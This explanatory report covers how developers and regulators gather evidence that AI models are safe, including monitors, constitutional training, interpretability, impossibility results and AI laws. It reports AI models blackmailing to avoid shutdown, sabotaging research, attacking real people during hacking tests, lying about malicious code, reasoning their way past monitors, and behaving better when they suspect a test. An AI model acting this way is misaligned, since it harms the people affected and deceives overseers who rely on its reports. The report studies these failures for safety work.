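OpenAI used a monitor to compare how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol behave. Both models carried out the last step of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents, while another AI model simulated most of the results of their actions. The monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra at level 3 or above 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI cites this as evidence that Astra is the better-behaved model.

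The conclusion assumes that the monitor catches misbehaviour about equally well in both models. If its detection rate for Astra were less than 47% of its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra could have misbehaved more often and still received fewer flags. This is a concern because in OpenAI's other tests, a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra. But Astra's actions alone were easier to judge than its predecessor's, and level 3 includes conspicuous acts such as deleting stored data without approval. The comparison is therefore more convincing for conspicuous misbehaviour than for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work.

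False alarms could also distort the comparison. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce about 27 flags for each model, most of Astra's 34. There are only 107 flags in total, so people could review them all and remove the false alarms.

Neither model received a level-4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. OpenAI has used synthetic cases to check that its monitor can raise such a flag. The absence of flags implies that these actions occur in at most about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind if the monitor catches all of them, or one in 9,000 if it catches only half.

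The models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. Astra expressed this suspicion in its reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had expressed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags. But OpenAI identified those tasks from the models' written reasoning, so it couldn't exclude any in which Astra suspected a test but didn't write it down.

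## Can a model be shown to have learned the values in its constitution?

A company monitors its models because they may try to do harm. Training on a written constitution addresses this earlier, by making a model less inclined to try. If the training worked perfectly, the model would behave well even in situations nobody had foreseen and when nobody was watching. But a developer can test only the situations it has thought of, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

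### From a list of principles to a description of character

In Anthropic's original method, from 2022, the constitution was a short list of principles. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers in the light of the principles and rewrote them, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then produced pairs of answers, and an AI system judged which answer in each pair fitted the principles better. These judgements replaced the human ratings that developers had used to train models to be harmless. (Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also rely on written rules, but they are filters and don't affect the model's values.)

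The current constitution leaves more to the model's judgement than the earlier version, which concentrated on explicit principles, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in about 20,000 words the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the constitution in supervised learning, where the model imitates good answers, and in reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for them.

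When a constitution relies on the model's judgement, the result of training is harder to grade. Two graders will usually agree on whether an answer broke a rule against revealing someone's address, but they may well disagree on whether it showed good judgement.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's recent practice. The company trains a model on AI-written documents about the constitution, then on conversations in which an assistant answers difficult questions as the constitution recommends. Finally, it rewards the model for good behaviour in a wide range of simulated tasks.

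### Three claims about a model's values

Suppose a developer trains a model this way and tests it on invented dilemmas. "The model attempted blackmail in none of 1,000 test runs" is an observable claim, because anyone with the transcripts can check it.

"The model will rarely do anything like that in new situations" is a claim about cases outside the test, so the invented dilemmas have to stand in for real ones, much as hired attackers stand in for criminals when a developer tests a filter. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests of this kind "still nascent". Using an ability once is enough to show that a model has it, but a test for misalignment (aims that differ from the developer's) has to establish what the model would choose to do whenever it had the opportunity.

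The claim that a model has no hidden aims is about why it behaves well. A model may conceal its aims, as discussed earlier, so behaviour alone cannot falsify this claim.

### Two models with the same record

Two models could respond to the same dilemma with identical, honest transcripts for different reasons. One might have honesty among its aims, while the other has a different aim and behaves honestly because it predicts that its developer would otherwise retrain it. Reading the transcripts more carefully or adding more dilemmas of the same kind would not distinguish them. Good behaviour is equally likely from either model, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of which is which is 1.

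Seth and Sankarapu consider tests of behaviour sufficient to show that a model has an ability, or to put limits on its bias, but not to show that it isn't deceptive or has no hidden objective.

Not every model with a hidden aim would conceal it perfectly, so a clean result usually provides some evidence. Let $h$ be the share of such models that would hide their aim throughout the tests. Suppose the others reveal it with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, and that a model without a hidden aim always passes. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is then:

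$$\Lambda = h + (1-h)(1-p)^n$$

As the number of tests grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches $h$. If a fifth of models with hidden aims would conceal them perfectly, no number of tests can cut the odds of a hidden aim by more than a factor of five. Someone who started with a 50% probability of a hidden aim could never get below about 17%. If $p$ is 1%, the first 500 tests provide nearly all of the available evidence.

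Nobody knows the value of $h$, but it must be close to zero for models that are too weak to deceive their testers. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, make this inability one of their main arguments. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and divide the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

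Constitutional training should reduce the middle factor. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought the science was too immature for a safety case to depend mainly on that factor. They preferred to argue that a model couldn't scheme, or that it couldn't do unacceptable harm if it did. Both the argument from inability and the evidence from clean tests become weaker as models improve.

### Teaching the reasons

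The claim about new situations is easier to study, because researchers can train a model on one kind of situation and test it on another. Kutasov and colleagues did this after Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down, because it had information that he was having an affair.

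The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic published these tests after it had finished the model's initial training, so the data for that training couldn't have described them. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over the three tests.

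| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

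Thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect unless they included good reasons for it. The quality of the reasoning also mattered in the answers that gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. When they left out that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

The result from training on advice is the best evidence that the training carries over to new situations. In the training conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, but in the tests the model itself had to act. A model that had only memorised what to do in the training examples would probably have failed those tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader automated assessment.

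Training directly on dilemmas similar to those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the tests became less informative. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because the developer loses its means of detecting a problem that it has not solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

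In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists an experiment in which teaching models the content of their written specification improved how the models generalised from later training.

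### Reciting the document and acting on it

A model might learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing many experimental models. The models that remembered more of the constitution also answered open-ended questions more in line with it and blackmailed less often, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it.

Less reassuringly, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference remained in Opus 4.5. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If good behaviour depends partly on the name, it may weaken in products where a business has renamed the model.

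Choosing training methods by their test scores can also inflate those scores. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and describe this process as one of the most important parts of the work. If a developer keeps the versions that do best on three tests, some of the improvement may be specific to those tests, which is Mayo's objection to choosing the best of many results. The separate assessment reduces this concern, but it also covers a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues say Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the dilemmas doesn't guarantee safety in all situations.

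Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who leads a different line of research at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character, Lindsey reported, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over much better than other training, since the training in their experiment with similar dilemmas carried over badly. But Lindsey's assessment makes it harder to assume that a method which worked on three dilemmas will work on a fourth.

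### A situation nobody had planned

An unplanned test of Claude's values came in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during the hacking tests described in the section on sandboxes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. The model claimed that its malicious code was an innocent mistake. Semafor contrasts this conduct with the constitution, which says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

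In October, AISI published replays of the most serious case. To continue long work, a model uses a summary of the task so far. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and added evidence that the person who maintained the software was real and had no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

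With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all Claude models.

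Interviewing Mythos 5 about its values would therefore have been misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of the training to test this. They also suspect that training that favours finishing tasks contributed. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning and wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

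In its explanations, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it wasn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept such an argument and raise no alarm.

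They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given in its chain of thought when it didn't try.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
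| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. It might attack more often where attacking is easier. So a clean result can reflect a lack of ability or opportunity, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

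Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour in its earlier hacking incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is another claim about untested situations. Järviniemi and colleagues say their results don't show how far the problem extends beyond hacking challenges.

### When a model suspects a test

The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise that the challenges were testing their alignment. Better training would explain the difference in attacks, but so would evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and behave differently because of it.

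Järviniemi and colleagues measured this awareness in two ways. They searched each model's chain of thought for signs that it suspected such a test, and they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility in 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose in 45% of its answers to the later question. Searching the chain of thought misses any suspicion the model didn't write down. Asking afterwards may overstate awareness, because the question can prompt the model to consider something it hadn't thought about during the task.

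Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share $r$ of the other runs, testers will observe a misbehaviour rate of:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1-a)\,r$$

If a model misbehaves in 1% of all runs, but suspects a test in 90% of them and never misbehaves in those, its misbehaviour rate in the remaining runs is 10%. If a model passes all 1,000 runs but suspected a test in 950, only the other 50 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. By the rule of three, its failure rate in such cases could be as high as 6%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs had counted.

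The correction is only as accurate as the measure of awareness. For Mythos 5, using the 2% figure would barely change the result, but using the 45% figure would imply attacks in 109% of the remaining runs, which is impossible. If the questions covered the same runs, the model must have attacked in some cases where it could later identify the test, so recognising a test when asked evidently doesn't always mean acting on that knowledge.

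Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains it.

A model can look worse than it is if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it may attack in the belief that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32% is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks went beyond its instructions even in a simulation.

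Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of a simulation. Some models also say they are in a simulation during ordinary use, so this belief doesn't guarantee that a model will behave badly only in tests.

Testers can try to correct for awareness in several ways:

- They can exclude the runs in which a model voices suspicion, as OpenAI did when it compared Astra with its predecessor. The remaining runs may differ from the excluded ones in other respects, and some may contain suspicion that the model didn't write down.
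- They can exclude a model altogether. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays because it suspected a simulation too often.
- They can make tests more realistic, for example by starting from records of real work. AISI is working on this, but more capable models may notice smaller flaws.
- They can alter the internal activity associated with suspicion and see whether the model then behaves worse. The alteration may have other effects too, which they would have to measure.

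It would also help to know how often a model voices suspicion that it is being tested during real work. If the rate is the same in tests and in use, suspicion alone can't make the test scores look better than the model's behaviour in use. If the rate is 90% in tests and 1% in real tasks, the scores are weak evidence of how the model behaves with customers.

Such comparisons mostly depend on models' written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. If a new model voices less suspicion than the previous one, it could be less suspicious, or it could just be writing down less of its reasoning.

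### Looking inside the model

Two models that behave the same way may still differ internally, so studying their internals could reveal differences that transcripts don't show. Lindsey argues that the need for this evidence is becoming more urgent, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers can test such methods by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asking other teams to discover it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can check what the teams find. Seth and Sankarapu cite an exercise of this kind, in which teams with tools for studying the model's internals did considerably better than a team without access to its data. The exercise shows that a hidden objective can be found. But because the less successful team lacked the data, the comparison doesn't show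 how much of the difference came from studying the internals.

Probes, the simple detectors mentioned in an earlier section, look for patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany deception. If a probe with the error rates reported there doesn't flag an answer, the likelihood ratio for deception is about 0.01 to 0.05, so the odds that the answer is deceptive fall by a factor of at least 19. Transcripts alone can't provide that kind of evidence when a model lies convincingly.

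Those rates apply to the kinds of deception the researchers used to develop and test the probes. An aim a model acquired by accident during training may produce a different pattern. A probe that always misses that pattern would not flag the model whether or not it had the aim, so the ratio would return to about 1. Planting more varied aims would make a probe's record more convincing, but researchers can plant only aims they have thought of.

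False alarms are also hard to measure. To find out how often an audit reports a hidden aim that isn't there, researchers need models that certainly have none. They can use models that nobody has deliberately given a hidden aim, but those models could still have acquired one by accident, which is what the audit is meant to find out.

A probe may also respond to the wrong thing. A model reading a novel about a liar probably has some internal activity related to lying, although it isn't lying itself. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network. They survey the field and find it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

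A complete account of how a model works would be much stronger evidence about hidden aims, but leading research teams have turned to more immediate goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

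Even partial methods make the claim about hidden aims easier to test. A developer can say in advance which internal findings would count against the claim, then let auditors look for them. If auditors find 80% of planted aims and wrongly report one in 10% of ordinary models, they are 0.22 times as likely to find nothing in a model with a planted aim as in an ordinary model (0.2/0.9). These rates are invented, and real ones would hold only for aims similar to the planted ones. Outside auditors would also need access to the model's internals, which Seth and Sankarapu say they usually lack.

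### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out any proof that an advanced AI system is safe. The simplest argument is that no one can test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. For any list of tests that anyone could run, there is a possible model that behaves well on every test and badly on some other prompt. Without other information about a model, tests therefore cannot prove that it will behave well on every prompt.

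Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computers can determine about programs, to methods that examine the program itself. Suppose a procedure could examine any program and always decide correctly whether it would ever do harm. For any program $P$, one could write a new program that runs $P$ in isolation and does something harmful if $P$ ever finishes. The new program is safe only if $P$ runs forever, so the procedure could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

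Real computers are finite, but Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to argue that no general procedure can certify safety across finite systems of every size either. A further result is that no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a safe system that modifies itself will still be safe after its next change.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that checking safety is also too slow. Yao counts a system as safe only if no possible input can make it cause a catastrophe. A single input that does so proves the system unsafe, but nobody knows a quick general method for proving that no such input exists. Yao concludes from this and other arguments that perfect safety through machine learning is impossible.

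These results don't rule out checking a particular system. A general procedure has to work for every possible system, including those designed to defeat it, but a developer needs to check only its own. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs finish, even though no program can decide this for every program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can in principle be checked at a given moment, although the check might take impractically long. The developer could then check each new version instead of predicting whether a change would be safe.

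A checker can certify only the systems it can prove safe and decline to certify the rest, including some that are actually safe. This gives developers a reason to build systems that are easy to check. The engineers behind seL4 designed their kernel with its proof in mind, but nobody designs the billions of numbers in a language model that way.

It is possible to gather useful evidence about how likely catastrophes are, even though proving them impossible is difficult. A safety case can aim to show that the probability of catastrophe is below a stated threshold. Yao's result describes the hardest cases and doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

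For a constitution, writing the specification is a more immediate problem than any of these theorems, because nobody has translated 20,000 words about character and judgement into the exact statement that a proof needs.

### Faults that nobody can find

Some results do apply to particular models. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer could plant certain faults that no practical test would detect. A buyer who doesn't trust the developer therefore can't rely on inspection alone. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable faults.

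Researchers may be able to remove a fault without finding it, by changing the model in a way that would destroy any fault of that kind. They would then need evidence that the removal method works. To test it, they could plant faults that they know how to trigger, apply the method and check whether the faults can still be triggered. As with approximate unlearning, the best assurance would combine such tests with a proof about the method.

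A developer could also seek assurance from how it trains a model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how this might work for an AI system that does research inside a company. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, and a human judge decides which one earns the reward. The rules of the debate should make honesty the best strategy for both systems.

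The developer would have to show that training has brought the systems close to their best strategies, that systems playing those strategies rarely give wrong answers, that continued training keeps errors rare during use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. The first claim requires evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward. This is a narrower question than whether the model has hidden aims, because the developer can define the reward exactly.

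Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to obtain that evidence, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong case of this kind. Their argument also allows for some errors, so it may suit a research system in an offline data centre, where a few bad answers do little damage. It would need further guarantees to cover a system that might cause a catastrophe with a single action.

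## What do laws and company frameworks accept as evidence?

Laws on advanced AI require much less evidence than a full safety case would contain. The four discussed here, from the EU and three American states, require developers to test their models, describe their controls or report serious incidents. None sets a minimum level of performance for controls.

### Europe requires tests

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious damage to public health, safety or society across the EU. Its *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests (red-teaming). Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to activeMind.legal's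 copy of *Article 55*. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

Adversarial tests provide evidence of performance, but the article doesn't set a passing score. A developer whose red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and one whose red team breaks only 10% have both carried out and documented a test. The second developer's compliance depends on what regulators accept as state of the art.

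A 2025 code of practice adds some detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the code. The developer must then give the AI Office a framework, which is a company policy for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. The code also requires a report on each model that justifies why its risks are acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This last requirement resembles Herley's advice to describe the evidence that would convince you that you are wrong.

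Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Developers that don't sign the code must show compliance another way. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can start fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California requires a description

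California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. According to the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include applying controls, reviewing before a release whether they are adequate, and using outsiders to assess how effective they are.

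The law requires the company to describe its approach to these subjects, but doesn't specify what the approach must be. For each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. If none were, it can say so. A company with a filter for questions about biological weapons doesn't have to publish how many dangerous requests the filter blocks, how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake, or how often the company's red team defeats a deliberately weakened version of it.

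The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company would break this rule if it made up a 99% blocking rate. It would be harder to prove a violation if the company claimed that its filter had prevented attacks, because that claim can't be disproved as worded, though the state could still argue that it was misleading.

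Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and they may know whether a company describes its controls accurately.

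A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. If a company promises that no red team will defeat its filter within 1,000 hours, and releases the model after one does so in 200, the violation is easy to prove. A company that promises "appropriate" testing takes much less risk. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

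### Incidents that nobody has to report

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Such reports could show that a control had failed, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

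The definition has one category that doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The section on sandboxes describes how Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Those break-ins probably don't meet any part of the definition, because the models didn't deceive Anthropic and nobody was injured.

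A year without critical incidents in California would be weak evidence that sandboxes had worked. Failures that happen often enough to be counted are the most useful for judging a control, and companies can keep most of them private.

### New York and Illinois go further

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, bringing the act closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists almost the same subjects for the framework as California's law does. The main difference is that companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each one. They have 72 hours to report a critical incident, which the bill defines as California does. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first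 violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also has a new office, funded by the large developers, to administer the law. These developers must register with it, but they report only names, addresses, owners and contacts, not their controls. The office's power to make rules may matter more, because it can consider requiring further reports that would help safety and transparency. It could therefore ask for performance figures without a new law.

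The office is still at an early stage. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. In November the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

A law signed in Illinois on 6 July 2026 is the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits from 2028. It gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer or receiving pay that depends on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's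 report, with permitted redactions.

The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, meaning how it assigns responsibility and makes sure people follow its procedures. An auditor could confirm that a developer tested its filter as promised and still have no view on whether the filter works. But if the framework includes a performance target, the auditor would have to check whether the developer met it. So the audit's value depends heavily on how precise the developer's promises are.

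| Law | What the developer must provide | Kind of evidence | Who checks | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Documented evaluations and adversarial tests | Performance, with no pass mark | The AI Office | The Commission can fine the developer |
| California, SB 53 | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | Mostly activity | The Attorney General, without regular inspections | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
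| New York, RAISE Act | Similar documents in more detail | Mostly activity | A new state office and the Attorney General | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois | Similar documents and an annual audit | Mostly activity | An auditor the developer hires | The auditor reports material deviations |

None of these laws requires measuring outcomes, which is understandable because nobody knows how to count the attacks a control prevented. All three state laws do require incident reports, which concern outcomes, but only when something has gone badly wrong.

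### What the companies promise

The American laws make companies follow their own frameworks, so what counts as evidence depends largely on what those frameworks contain. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in force at the end of 2025 were more specific about controls than the laws are. Anthropic's framework required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's framework required a safety case before a model with certain dangerous abilities became generally available. OpenAI's framework required a report on the controls, which an internal advisory group reviewed before the company's leaders made a decision.

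All three companies therefore asked for evidence of how well their controls performed and an argument that this performance would keep harm acceptably low. But each company judged its own evidence. If some was missing, its framework called for holding back the release or adding controls, and the company decided whether the gap was serious enough to require either.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes a table of possible ways to assess controls. It lists three kinds of evidence for the claim that malicious users can't get dangerous help from a model. The first is red-teaming by experts and automated systems, with success measured against the resources used. The second is the number of jailbreaks found in monitoring and reports from earlier releases. The third is results from jailbreak benchmarks and from programs that reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks.

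These are sensible choices, and the first would measure the resources an attack requires, which can be used to estimate risk. A count of jailbreaks found by monitoring is less useful unless OpenAI also knows how many its monitors miss. The larger problem is that the table lists options but not what result would be good enough.

Stelling and colleagues criticise this kind of vagueness across the industry. They think a framework should set two measurable thresholds in advance, one for the danger and one for the control. For example, if novices with the model can complete a certain share of the steps towards a weapon, a red team of a stated size must fail to defeat the controls. They also think the company should use a risk model to explain why that result would be enough, and commit to pausing if it can't achieve that result.

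One study graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A framework that matched the best company's score on each criterion would get 54%. On the treatment of risk, which includes controls, the median was 21%, and combining the best scores would also give 54%.

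Some of the lowest scores are on questions that matter when evidence is missing. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, an outsider can't tell whether a weak test result should stop a release. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

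Several companies measure their risk relative to what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. Safety cases that count only the risk a model adds have the same problem.

The grades apply to documents, so they don't show how well anyone's controls work. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its framework. A company with excellent controls and a vague framework would score badly. Their standard is also demanding for an industry whose risk management methods are still new. But the vagueness matters now that California can penalise a company for breaking its framework, because a regulator can only enforce promises it can check.

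### Rules that presume access nobody has

A company can comply with a law even when no outsider can verify its claims. Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure how common this is by comparing the evidence that each of 21 governance instruments accepts with the access outside evaluators have. The instruments include laws, voluntary standards and an international treaty.

Each instrument was coded in four steps, which identified what it explicitly requires, what would have to be true of a model for that requirement to be meaningful, what evidence the instrument accepts, and how much access that evidence assumes. There are five levels of access. The first is asking the model questions, the second is reading the developer's documents, the third is seeing some of the model's internal activity, and the fourth is having the weights, training data and details of the training. The fifth covers state bodies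 with special legal powers.

The comparison used the highest level of access that evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. An instrument was rated green if evaluators could routinely check its claims, amber if they could check them only partly or would need better access arrangements, and red if the necessary access wasn't available at scale.

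Three of the 21 rows were red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Sixteen were amber, including Article 55. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and questionnaires, was partly green, and a United Nations resolution had no colour. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that no instrument matches the available access for everything it covers.

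AI Verify did best because most of its claims are modest ones, about matters such as bias and resistance to specified inputs, which an outsider can test by using the system. Observing behaviour alone can't settle claims that a model has no hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on summaries for the rest. They also had to judge what each instrument implicitly presumes, which affects the result for SB 53. They coded SB 53 and Article 55 as assuming the same access, which is querying the model and reading the developer's documents, but made one red and the other amber.

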